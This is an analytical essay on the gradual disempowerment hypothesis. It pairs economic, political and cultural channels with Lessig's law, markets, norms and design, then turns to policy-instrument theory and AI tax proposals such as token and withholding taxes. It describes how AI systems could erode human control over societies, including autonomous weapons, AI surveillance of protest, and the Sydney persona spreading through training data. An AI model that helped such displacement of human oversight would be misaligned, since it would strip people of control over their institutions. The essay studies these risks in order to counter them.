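# Matching Law, Markets, Norms and Design to the Economic, Political and Cultural Channels of AI Disempowerment

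## What are the three channels of disempowerment and the four modalities of regulation?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies step by step, as AI systems take over the work and judgement those societies now need from humans. Firms, governments and private users hand tasks to AI because it is cheaper or does them better. Each decision is sensible on its own, but after enough of them, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. No one has to seize power for this to happen, unlike in the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, where a machine does so in a short time.

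*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the influence they now have through three systems, or channels: the economy, the state and culture. A separate theory, from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, sorts constraints on behaviour into four kinds, or modalities: law, social norms, markets and architecture.

The matching claim is the hypothesis that each channel of disempowerment has its own proper remedy among the four modalities: taxes and markets for lost economic leverage, law for governments that stop responding to citizens, norms for culture, and the design of AI systems for all three. It combines existing proposals, but no single author defends the full set of pairings, and it needs testing.

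### How people lose influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people to the extent they do. The first is explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, boycott companies, go on strike, and choose what to buy. The second is implicit, and comes from these systems' need for people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them alive and reasonably willing, whatever its constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than votes and boycotts, and that people underrate it because no one has ever seen a society run without it.

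The economy depends on people for labour and spending, and people depend on it for income. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60% of GDP for over a century. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they have useful work themselves. If AI does all this work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and most of the spending that now shapes the coffee trade stops. Strikes also lose their force, because employers can use AI instead.

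Income from another source would not fully fix this. People might live well on dividends or a government payment while AI systems directed a growing share of spending and investment, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

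The state's dependence on people is clearest with soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and they may refuse because they come from the same population as the crowd. Autonomous weapons remove that check, and AI surveillance might let the government break up the protest before it forms. AI could similarly weaken the checks that come from officials, who apply rules with some discretion, and from workers, whose taxes fund the budget.

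Kulveit and colleagues use evolutionary theory to describe culture, treating ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, these variants have needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could loosen that limit.

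Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles went into the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case is suggestive, but humans did the posting and reporting, and Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harms small.

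Competition drives all of this. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and states in military or economic rivalry face the same risk. People also can't count on one system to correct another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI have the same tools. A remedy can also backfire by making people depend more on another system that is itself at risk, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden.

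Most of this argument is reasoning about mechanisms, supported by history. A good deal of it depends on how much of a government's good behaviour comes from elections and how much from needing its citizens, and nobody has measured this.

### Four ways to constrain behaviour

In *The New Chicago School* (1998), Lessig set out to combine two ways of explaining behaviour that scholars had kept separate, one through prices and one through social norms. He developed the scheme in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) and again in *Code version 2.0* (2006), where he draws the regulated person as a "pathetic dot" and asks what constrains it.

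Law constrains people through the threat of state punishment. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets duties for AI companies and threatens fines for breaching them. Norms constrain people through a community's disapproval. Many people still look down on romance with a chatbot, though Kulveit and colleagues note that some people are working, for their own reasons, to reduce that stigma. Markets constrain people through price. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, so an employer who prefers the human has to pay more.

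Architecture is the physical or technical make-up of the world, which makes some acts easy and others impossible. Lessig's examples include speed bumps and the wide boulevards that Napoleon III had cut through Paris, which made the city much harder for insurgents to barricade. In software, the architecture is the code. AI vendors now usually modify the models they sell so that Sydney does not reappear, and customers have no say in this. For AI, architecture means design, which includes how developers train and build systems, which defaults they set, and what they connect the systems to.

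The four modalities also differ in timing. Lessig points out that law punishes people after they act. Norms mostly do too, though people also absorb them and hold back in advance. Price and architecture constrain people as they act. This difference could matter a good deal for AI, because a fine for an unlawful automated decision comes after the decision has harmed someone, while software that requires a human signature to proceed prevents the decision without one.

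Lessig's most useful point for the matching claim is that law can regulate people's behavior directly or by changing one of the other three constraints. In his standard example, a government that wants less smoking can ban it. It can also act through the market by taxing cigarettes, through norms by paying for advertisements that make smoking shameful, or through architecture by making manufacturers cut the nicotine in cigarettes.

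The same options exist for AI. Suppose a legislature wants doctors to stay in charge of diagnosis. It could forbid diagnosis by AI alone, tax each automated diagnosis, run a campaign encouraging patients to ask for a doctor, or require software that withholds a result until a doctor signs it. All four begin with a statute, but only the ban acts directly, while the others work through the market, norms and software design.

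Indirect regulation makes governments less accountable. In 1988 the Reagan administration ordered doctors in federally funded family planning clinics not to discuss abortion as a method of family planning, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Rust v. Sullivan*. Patients in these clinics would mistake government policy for their doctor's medical opinion. Lessig objects that this hides who is responsible, so voters cannot hold anyone accountable. A government that quietly made AI companies steer their assistants' answers would hide its responsibility in the same way, on a far larger scale.

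### The matching claim as a grid

Three channels and four modalities make twelve possible pairings. The grid below gives one illustrative remedy for each pairing and marks the six identified in the matching claim.

| Channel | Law | Markets | Norms | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Limits on AI systems owning assets | Taxes on AI revenue, subsidies for human work (matched) | Customers' preference for firms that employ people | AI agents that bargain for workers and consumers (matched) |
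| Political | Mandatory human oversight of critical decisions (matched) | Subsidies for human staff in public offices | Officials' readiness to refuse unlawful orders | Government systems whose outputs citizens can understand (matched) |
| Cultural | Rules on AI-made content | Grants for human artists | Customs that favour human agency (matched) | Models that do not exploit users' psychological weaknesses (matched) |

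The idea of matching modalities to channels comes partly from a short list of interventions in Kulveit and colleagues. They propose regulation that mandates human oversight and limits what AI systems may do or own, progressive taxation of AI revenues, and cultural norms that support human agency. These can be read as law, market and norm, though Kulveit and colleagues don't label them that way or assign one to each channel. Their regulation includes keeping AI out of some markets, which is a legal remedy for an economic problem. Their tax would pay for human participation in "key sectors", which could be anything from farming to the courts.

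The design column draws on another part of the same paper, which calls for AI outputs that people can understand and for AI "delegates" that represent a person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to get around a rule grows with the value it gives up, and a country that limits AI alone may fall behind countries that don't.

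Lessig partly supports the claim that each channel calls for one modality, but his own claim is weaker. He thinks the best choice depends on context. Norms may work well in a small, close-knit community, and as the ties loosen, law or the market may become the next best option. He allows that one modality may dominate in a given setting, and argues that code does so in cyberspace. But he always asks which *mix* of modalities the regulator should use.

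One problem with the grid is that its categories overlap. A tax is a law that works through prices. Ownership seems to belong to markets, but it rests on property law, and Lessig says that property and contract law constitute markets. A rule requiring a human signature is a law that works through design. The channels also overlap. A trade union bargains over wages and campaigns in elections, and a public broadcaster belongs to both the state and culture.

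The claim holds if remedies are classified by the constraint a person or firm faces, regardless of who imposed it. A tax on AI revenue then counts as a market remedy, even though a parliament passed it, because it affects the company through prices. This rule is workable, but the pairings are less independent than the grid suggests. Most remedies in the grid, including nearly all of those in the markets column, depend on legislation, so if the political channel fails and lawmakers stop answering to citizens, the economic remedies are at risk too.

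### Objections to Lessig and to the gradual scenario

Both frameworks have serious critics. Mayer-Schönberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, objects that Lessig thinks of citizens as shoppers whose choices add up to a good outcome if they have enough options and information. On privacy, for example, Lessig first proposed a kind of tradable property right in personal data and later replaced it with contracts. Mayer-Schönberger prefers the European approach, in which people keep a say in how others use their data even after handing it over.

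Mayer-Schönberger also rejects what he sees as Lessig's linear account, in which markets shape technology and technology shapes society. His example is cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. In Lessig's account, Netscape created them in 1994 for commerce, and commercial pressure then led to ever more tracking. In Mayer-Schönberger's account, Netscape's engineers expected cookies to vanish when the user closed the browser, but online shops worked out how to make them last. Privacy experts and informed users grew worried, so in 1997 the engineers issued a new standard, and browsers gained tools for refusing cookies. No legal threat forced these changes, and neither did the market, because the browsers were free and unhappy users had almost nowhere else to go.

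Podcasts are an example of the same point from the other side. Apple built the iPod for music, but in 2003 a user showed how to load it with audio files from the internet. Apple didn't add podcasts to its own software until 2005.

Lessig's best defence is in his own writing. He wrote in *The Law of the Horse* that cyberspace "has no nature", and in *Code version 2.0* he calls the four constraints interdependent and open to change. Mayer-Schönberger himself grants that Lessig shows one social institution, the market, shaping technology. The cookie story also fits the four modalities rather well, because public disapproval changed the code against market pressure. So the criticism weakens Lessig's forecasts more than his categories, and the matching claim uses only the categories.

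A response to AI disempowerment should still borrow the four modalities with care. A remedy that restores only people's ability to buy things would treat them as shoppers, which is Mayer-Schönberger's complaint. And if online shops could turn the cookie from a short-lived file into a tracking device, users and companies will find unplanned uses for protective AI designs too.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of the gradual scenario from August 2026, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes things worse. People in their account mostly look on, whereas historically they have organised and fought. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules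 on the use of AI.

Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also doubts that every country will follow the same path. The EU's labour protections may soften the shock, China's government can control deployment tightly, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. His "social singularity" is an upheaval set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI and strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

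Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies will use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion, while AI policing makes protest harder. Their argument about need supports a stronger reply. A writers' strike hurts a studio because the studio cannot get its scripts any other way. AI would remove that leverage, so the past successes of this kind of resistance are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

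Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Jedlička is persuasive about the years when employers and governments still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive about what may come after. This matters for the matching claim because remedies that depend on public pressure have a better chance early. Jedlička's point about national differences holds in both periods, because a remedy that suits the EU's institutions may fail under China's, whatever channel it is meant for.

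## When does assigning one modality to each channel work?

Economists have studied a claim much like the matching claim since the 1950s. A government has several goals, such as full employment and stable prices, and several policies it can adjust, such as taxes and interest rates. Economists call the goals targets and the policies instruments, and they have worked out when it makes sense to give each target its own instrument. For AI disempowerment, the targets are economic leverage, political responsiveness and cultural influence, and the instruments are taxes, law and norms.

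### Counting instruments and pairing them

Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, gave the theory its classic form in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). He described an economy as a set of linear equations and showed that a government can hit all its targets exactly only if it has at least as many independent instruments as targets. Instruments are independent if they move the targets in different proportions. If a tax on AI profits and a tax on data centres both add 1 to leverage and take 0.4 from responsiveness, they count as one instrument, because no combination of them does anything that one couldn't do alone.

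Three modalities for three channels would pass this test, but the test doesn't determine which modality to assign to which channel. In Tinbergen's equations, any instrument can affect any target, and the government solves for all the settings together. Del Rio and Howlett (2013) object in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* that later writers turned this into a rule of one tool per goal, although Tinbergen expected complicated policies to be mixtures almost always.

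The argument for pairing comes from the economist Robert Mundell's *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962). Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment and external balance, meaning that the money flowing in from abroad matches the money flowing out. Its instruments are the interest rate and the government budget. Each affects both targets because it changes how much people spend, including on imports. But a higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so relative to the budget, the interest rate has more influence on the external balance.

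Mundell showed that a country's payments deficit grows if the government uses taxes to control it while the central bank uses interest rates to maintain employment. Suppose the country has full employment but more money is leaving than arriving. The government raises taxes so that people buy fewer imports, which closes the gap but causes a recession. The central bank then cuts interest rates to restore employment. Spending and imports return to their original levels, but capital now leaves because it earns less at home, so the gap is wider than at the start. Each further round widens it. If the central bank instead uses interest rates to close the gap and the government uses taxes to maintain employment, each round narrows it.

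Mundell's principle is to pair policies with the objectives "on which they have the most influence", and he measures influence by comparing ratios. Ratios matter because one modality could be the strongest in every channel. Suppose one unit of law adds 3 to responsiveness and 2 to leverage, while one unit of tax adds 0.5 to responsiveness and 1 to leverage. Law is six times as strong as tax on responsiveness but only twice as strong on leverage, so the principle assigns law to responsiveness, the political target, and tax to leverage, the economic one. If both targets are 10 and two agencies each keep adjusting their own instrument, they settle at 2.5 units of law and 5 of tax. If the agencies swap targets, each correction to one target forces a larger correction to the other, in the opposite direction.

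To justify pairing taxes with the economic channel, we need to know whether taxes help that channel, how they affect the other channels, and how the other modalities would affect the economic channel.

The warning applies only partly to AI. Mundell's government wants to avoid surpluses as well as deficits, but citizens rarely complain that their government is too responsive, so only harmful spillovers cause difficulty. In the invented case above, five units of law alone would bring leverage to 10 and responsiveness to 15, and no further action would be needed.

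### What harmful spillovers cost

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| One unit of | Economic leverage | Political responsiveness | Cultural influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | +1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Norms | −0.3 | 0 | +1 |

Each harmful spillover is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that depends on taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens. A law that keeps AI firms answerable to the government may also give officials some influence over what AI systems tell people. A norm of avoiding AI could leave workers who follow it less productive than those who don't, and so weaken their bargaining power.

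Suppose each channel needs a gain of 10. If policymakers set each instrument at 10 and ignore the spillovers, leverage rises by only 7, responsiveness by 6 and cultural influence by 5. To hit all three targets, the amounts of tax (T), law (L) and norms (N) have to satisfy three equations:

- T − 0.3N = 10
- L − 0.4T = 10
- N − 0.5L = 10

The solution is about 15.4 units of tax, 16.2 of law and 18.1 of norms. The spillovers therefore raise the total needed for success by about two-thirds, from 30 units to nearly 50.

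Three separate bodies can approach this solution without solving the equations if each watches one channel and raises its own instrument by whatever that channel still lacks. In the second round, they set their instruments to 13, 14 and 15, and the gains become 8.5, 8.8 and 8. In the third, they set them to 14.5, 15.2 and 17, and every channel's gain reaches 9.4. Assigning one modality to each channel works here even without coordination, as long as each body can see how its channel is doing and the spillovers stay small.

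How small the spillovers must be depends on their product. One extra unit of tax lowers responsiveness by 0.4, which requires 0.4 more law to offset. That law lowers cultural influence by 0.2, which requires 0.2 more norms. Those norms lower leverage by 0.06, which requires 0.06 more tax. This 0.06 is the product of the three spillovers, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3. If the product reached 1, every unit of tax would require at least one more, and no non-negative settings would meet the targets.

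The required settings become impractically high well before that point. Policymakers would have to set every instrument at 20 if all three spillovers were 0.5, and at 100 if they were 0.9.

Removing one spillover breaks the loop. If norms no longer reduced leverage, policymakers could set tax at 10, then law at 14 to offset the effect of the tax, then norms at 17 to offset the effect of the law, without having to readjust the tax. A remedy with no side effects on the other channels may therefore be worth more than a stronger remedy that has them.

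Limits on the instruments cause a different problem. Suppose companies would move abroad if the tax went above 12. Law and norms could still reach their targets, but leverage would rise by only about 6.8. The government would have to find a second economic instrument or accept the smaller gain.

The example also assumes that someone controls each instrument. A central bank can set an interest rate, but no one sets norms in the same way. Tax and law are independent in Tinbergen's sense, but both usually depend on the same legislature.

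### Why uncertainty favours a mix

Tinbergen and Mundell assume that policymakers know what their instruments do. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), Brainard dropped that assumption and found that the best policy generally uses every available instrument, even for a single target. This is a serious problem for the claim that each channel should be assigned one modality, because the effects of any remedy for AI disempowerment are very uncertain.

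In a simple example, one channel has a target of 10 and one instrument. Each unit of the instrument adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If policymakers use x units, the expected squared shortfall is (10 − x)² + 0.25x². The first term is the square of the average miss. The second comes from uncertainty about the instrument's strength and grows with x. Using the full 10 units leaves an expected squared shortfall of 25, while the best choice, 8 units, leaves 20. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) derives the same result for interest rates. The best response is 80% of what it would be under certainty when the average effect is twice the standard deviation, and 50% when the two are equal.

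If a second instrument has the same average and standard deviation as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the best policy uses about 4.4 units of each. The expected squared shortfall drops to about 11.1 because one instrument sometimes works well when the other works poorly. Four such instruments, one for each modality, would reduce it to about 5.9. So even if law is the best single modality for the political channel, relying on law alone is probably a mistake.

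The gain from using both instruments depends on their failing for different reasons. If their effects have a correlation of 0.5, the best mix leaves about 15.8. If their effects always rise and fall together, it leaves 20, no better than one instrument. Williams gives the real example of the Federal Reserve, which can lower its short-term interest rate or buy bonds. In his model, both work through the same link to the economy, but bond purchases add some uncertainty of their own. The best policy in the model is to use only the interest rate until it reaches zero, and only then buy bonds.

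Two statutes that rely on the same regulator will both fail if AI companies capture it, which could easily happen, so the second statute adds little protection. A professional norm among judges or journalists might be weaker than either statute, but it could survive the regulator's failure, so combining it with the first statute would protect more than adding the second.

Brainard's other lesson, that uncertainty calls for smaller doses, suits AI less well. The Federal Reserve (2024) describes his method as finding the best policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjusting it, which in the example above cuts the dose from 10 to 8. But under a squared shortfall, a gain of 12 counts as just as bad as a gain of 8. If people would happily accept 12 and might never recover from 8, policymakers should use more than 10 units when they are unsure, provided the side effects are tolerable.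 The case for mixing still stands, because it makes a very bad result less likely.

### Which combinations help and which get in the way

Environmental regulators have found that some policy instruments cancel each other out, whereas Brainard's mathematics assumes that their effects add up. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Designing Smart Regulation* condenses the final chapter of Gunningham and Grabosky's book *Smart Regulation* (1998), which draws mainly on pollution and conservation. Gunningham and Sinclair favour mixes of instruments in most cases, but reject "smorgasbordism", the assumption that a government should use every instrument it has, because firms can comply with only so many rules and public money is limited.

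A legal minimum combines well with voluntary effort that goes beyond it. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, firms volunteered to cut toxic emissions further than the law required. Without the legal minimum, other firms could have polluted more while the volunteers cleaned up. The same combination could work for AI if a law required every hospital to have some human staff and professional norms encouraged hospitals to have more than the minimum.

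Using both a price and a detailed command to change the same behaviour usually works badly. A carbon tax lets each firm decide how much to cut, so the firms with the cheapest options cut most. Adding a fixed efficiency standard takes that choice away and raises the total cost. Similarly, a tax on automated diagnoses would let a hospital keep its doctors where they matter most and pay the tax elsewhere. If the law also required a doctor's signature on every diagnosis, the hospital would lose that choice and still pay the tax.

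Gunningham and Sinclair accept the waste when the harm is concentrated in one place, such as a river that collects farm chemicals. Criminal courts might be a comparable case for AI, because a justice ministry that faced only a tax could pay it and replace human judges with AI.

Other mixes fail because one government policy undermines another. Australia asked its industries to reduce greenhouse gases voluntarily while it subsidised diesel fuel through the tax system. A country that paid grants to human artists while giving companies tax breaks for replacing their staff with AI would create a similar conflict.

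Two of their cases bear on whether a single modality can work alone. Governments first fined oil tankers for deliberately spilling oil, which achieved almost nothing, partly because no one could watch the ships. Then a new regime required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. This worked because shipowners depended on insurers, shipbuilders and the societies that certify ships, none of which had reason to help them evade the rule. In Lessig's terms, the remedy was architecture, but it needed a law to require it and commercial partners to enforce it.

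The other case, about norms, is the self-regulation scheme that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. They ran it through their own institute, using education and peer pressure, and it became one of the most effective schemes of its kind. Even so, some operators ignored it, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could threaten criminal penalties. Norms in culture have no such regulator to back them, and creating one could increase the state's power over culture.

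Governments can also use instruments in sequence, starting with the mildest and moving to a stricter one if it fails. Australia let its industry phase out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily, but passed a law that would impose quotas automatically if firms missed their targets. It set the trigger well below its treaty limit so that the quotas would take effect before the country exceeded that limit. A legislature could do the same with AI, for example by passing a tax on AI revenue that takes effect only if labour's share of national income falls below a fixed level.

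Gunningham and Sinclair advise against this gradual approach where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible, because a species, for example, may be extinct before the regulator finds a measure that works. In those cases they would apply several instruments at once. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, so on this advice a government shouldn't wait for a tax to fail before trying law and norms.

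del Rio and Howlett offer a simple scale for judging a pair of instruments. Let each achieve 1 when used alone. If the two together achieve less than 1, they are in strong conflict, and between 1 and 2 they conflict weakly. At exactly 2 they are fully complementary, and above 2 each makes the other more effective. Few real mixes come from a plan, though, because governments tend to pile new rules on top of old ones. del Rio and Howlett think technical analysis is enough only in simple cases, and that policies with many goals, spread across several fields and levels of government, also need bargaining. AI disempowerment is about as far from the simple case as a problem can get.

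### Can a compromised system still correct another?

All of this assumes that the system applying the remedy still works. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that it won't. The paper considers a future in which AI matches people across most cognitive work. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to greatly worsen "policy myopia", the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow risks. Governments would then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, lose the skill to judge AI recommendations, and hand over more decisions. This would harm the economy, the state and culture together, so Sahoo concludes that attempts to use one to regulate another would fail.

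If that were true, every remedy in the matching claim would be hopeless. But Sahoo assumes no particular size of spillover between the systems, because the model contains no such spillover. It tracks a single quantity, C, the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI recommendations:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and U is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If institutions delegate every decision and human capacity goes unused, that capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. The equation doesn't separate the economy, the state and culture, so it can't represent one of them failing to correct another.

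The equation's second problem is that capacity can never rise. Because institutions can't rebuild it, any steady amount of delegation eventually brings it down to zero, whatever the rates. Sahoo reports that ordinary safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, only postpone the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35, and treats the fact that the endpoint stays the same across a wide range of decay rates as a sign of robustness. But the model assumes irreversibility, so the simulations can't count as evidence for it.

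Sahoo's historical evidence doesn't fill the gap. It consists of US federal spending on prevention, which Sahoo says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. Those percentages can't be right, because they imply a total federal budget of under $180 billion, and the actual budget was about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even a correct series would describe only one government's priorities, mostly before AI affected them.

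Sahoo's remedies also count against the claim that one system can never correct another. They include capital controls and limits on corporate political speech, which are laws that restrain economic power. A fairer reading is that correction fails once the correcting system is thoroughly compromised, so people have to build such barriers early.

The earlier example gives a rough measure of "thoroughly". Suppose AI companies gain so much influence over lawmakers that a unit of law adds only 0.5 to responsiveness instead of 1, while still reducing cultural influence by 0.5. The three targets can still be met, but doing so now takes about 34.5 units of law, 18.2 of tax and 27.3 of norms. If law keeps only a tenth of its strength, meeting them takes 380 units of law, which is mathematically possible but hopeless in practice. The equations stop having a workable solution only when law has lost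 at least 94% of its effect.

The outcome is much worse if all three modalities weaken together, as Sahoo fears. The targets then become unreachable once each modality has lost about 61% of its strength. At least with these made-up numbers, a society can survive one badly compromised system more easily than three moderately compromised ones. Sahoo's proposed barriers between the systems, which are meant to stop the capture of one from spreading to the others, are therefore a better idea than the claim of certain failure would suggest.

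## Can taxes and public ownership restore lost economic leverage?

The matching claim is that taxes and markets are the right tools for addressing economic disempowerment. To judge this pairing, it helps to separate three things people lose when nobody needs their work: their wages, their purchasing power (the share of the economy's output they can buy in competition with other buyers), and the power to withhold labour, as dockers do when they close a port by striking.

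A government can restore people's income without restoring their relative purchasing power or their ability to strike. Suppose households account for $70 of the $100 an economy spends each year. AI then raises total spending to $1,000, while government payments keep households at $70. Nobody's income has fallen, but the household share of spending has dropped from 70% to 7%, which is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Payments preserve that share only if they grow as fast as the economy. Even then, they don't restore the ability to strike, since someone living on payments, like a pensioner, can be comfortable for decades but has no work to withhold.

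The evidence that AI is already costing people jobs is mixed, and most people still have a wage to bargain over. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that people starting out in AI-exposed jobs did worse while experienced workers held steady. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, mentions layoffs at Amazon, Meta and UPS during a period of record spending on AI, but calls the evidence mixed on whether job losses show up in economy-wide figures.

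### How much a government can raise from wages

When wages fall, governments also lose tax revenue. Irwin and colleagues take their framework from economists Korinek and Lockwood, who in 2025 described two stages of an AI-driven economy. In the first, labour's share of income falls substantially, but people still account for most consumption, so a government can tax what they buy. In the second, artificial general intelligence both produces and consumes. People's purchases are then a small part of the economy, and the government has to decide how much of the AI capital to "harvest" each year.

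As Irwin and colleagues present it, Korinek and Lockwood's ceiling on labour tax revenue, as a share of GDP, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much taxable labour shrinks when the tax rises. One simple way to derive the formula is to assume that output is proportional to labour raised to the power 1 − α, and that labour is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε, where τ is the tax rate. Revenue is then proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)), which peaks when τ is 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the ceiling.

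With a capital share of 0.4, close to today's US figure, and ε at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 46% of GDP. With a capital share of 0.8, it is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Doubling ε to 1 lowers these ceilings to 37.5% and 17%, so when the capital share is 0.8, the ceiling depends almost entirely on that share.

No government would get near either ceiling, because that would require tax rates of 77% and 91%. More realistically, if the tax on wages stays at 30%, revenue falls from 18% of GDP to 6% just as more people need support.

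### A surcharge on tokens

One proposed replacement is a tax on the AI that does the work. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes take about a third of what an employer spends on a worker, according to Wossnig, and a company that automates the job avoids most of that. A "robot tax" is any tax meant to close the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on machines.

Another argument for taxing automation concerns purchasing power. A firm that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving, but other firms bear most of the loss when the worker spends less. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, credit this point to Falk and Tsoukalas, who conclude that firms will automate more than is good for them as a group unless a tax makes each one pay for the lost demand. There is little real-world experience with such policies. South Korea changed its tax credit for investment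 in automation in 2017, and Faivre and Cen report one study suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies usually bill by the token. The company would owe a percentage of that bill to the country where the customer is, so Argentina would collect tax on Argentine use even if the data centre were in Texas. Small AI companies would be exempt.

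The cloud company that runs the model would act as tax inspector, in up to three steps:

1. It compares the number of tokens the AI company reports with its own logs. This is harder than it sounds. An AI company can split the same text into tokens in several ways, quietly swap in a cheaper model, or use reasoning tokens that an outsider never sees.
2. If the count can't be trusted, the government charges a standard amount based on average use for that kind of model and language. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway's "norm taxes".
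3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its system generates text. Companies will resist, because this exposes their intellectual property.

Irwin and colleagues concede that only the last step would work today, since nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. They still rate the tax's auditability as "high". A company that runs an AI model on its own computers escapes all three steps, because no cloud company is involved. For that case they suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, which go well beyond what most tax authorities have ever asked for.

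They compare the token tax with several alternatives, whose main weaknesses are roughly these:

| Alternative | What the government would tax or change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher corporation tax | Company profits | Companies can book profits in other countries |
| Automation levy | Layoffs caused by automation | Hard to prove the cause, and misses people never hired |
| Denied deductions | Investment in automation | Hard to say which investments count |
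| Payroll tax reform | The extra tax on human work | A cut loses revenue |
| Wealth or capital gains tax | The owners' gains | Owners can shelter or move their wealth |
| Compute tax | Number of computing operations | Revenue falls as software becomes more efficient |

The last row is less of an advantage for the token tax than Irwin and colleagues suggest. They imagine a model that improves until it can write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation. A compute tax then raises half as much, while the token tax, they say, raises the same amount. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition makes the company pass the saving on to customers, the price and the tax revenue both halve.

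A fixed charge per token would avoid this but would be much worse. The writer Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, points out that token prices have fallen about two-hundred-fold a year. At that rate, a one-cent charge on ten cents' worth of tokens starts as a 10% tax, but a year later the same tokens cost a twentieth of a cent and the charge is twenty times their price. He also objects that AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they can lower the count without changing anything else. A percentage tax is less exposed to both problems, and ordinary sales invoices might be enough to check much of it.

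The more serious flaw is that the tax exempts sales between businesses. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumption so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. A student would pay the tax on a chatbot, but an employer that bought AI from another business to replace its accountants would not. The tax therefore fails as a robot tax, because it doesn't change the employer's choice between a person and a machine. It could still fund public payments that replace some income.

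Politicians and executives have suggested simpler versions. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, with the proceeds set aside for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

### Taxing profits that leave the country

For most countries, the companies that earn the AI profits are based abroad. Wossnig notes that British customers of OpenAI deal with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent, which Britain's ordinary corporation tax doesn't reach. Even a British subsidiary would not help much. Suppose one sells £100 million of AI services in Britain, spends £60 million on servers and staff, and pays its parent £38 million to license the model. It reports a profit of £2 million and, at a 25% rate, owes £0.5 million. A 10% tax on its sales would raise £10 million. A 30% withholding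 tax, charged on the licence fee as it leaves the country, would raise £11.4 million.

Wossnig simulated this problem for a country like Britain that imports its AI. In the model, half of the economy uses AI, and the AI's foreign owner takes a quarter of the value added there as rent, which is profit above what competition would allow. This rent comes to about 13% of national output. The results depend heavily on which tax the country chooses.

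| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI (% of output) | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

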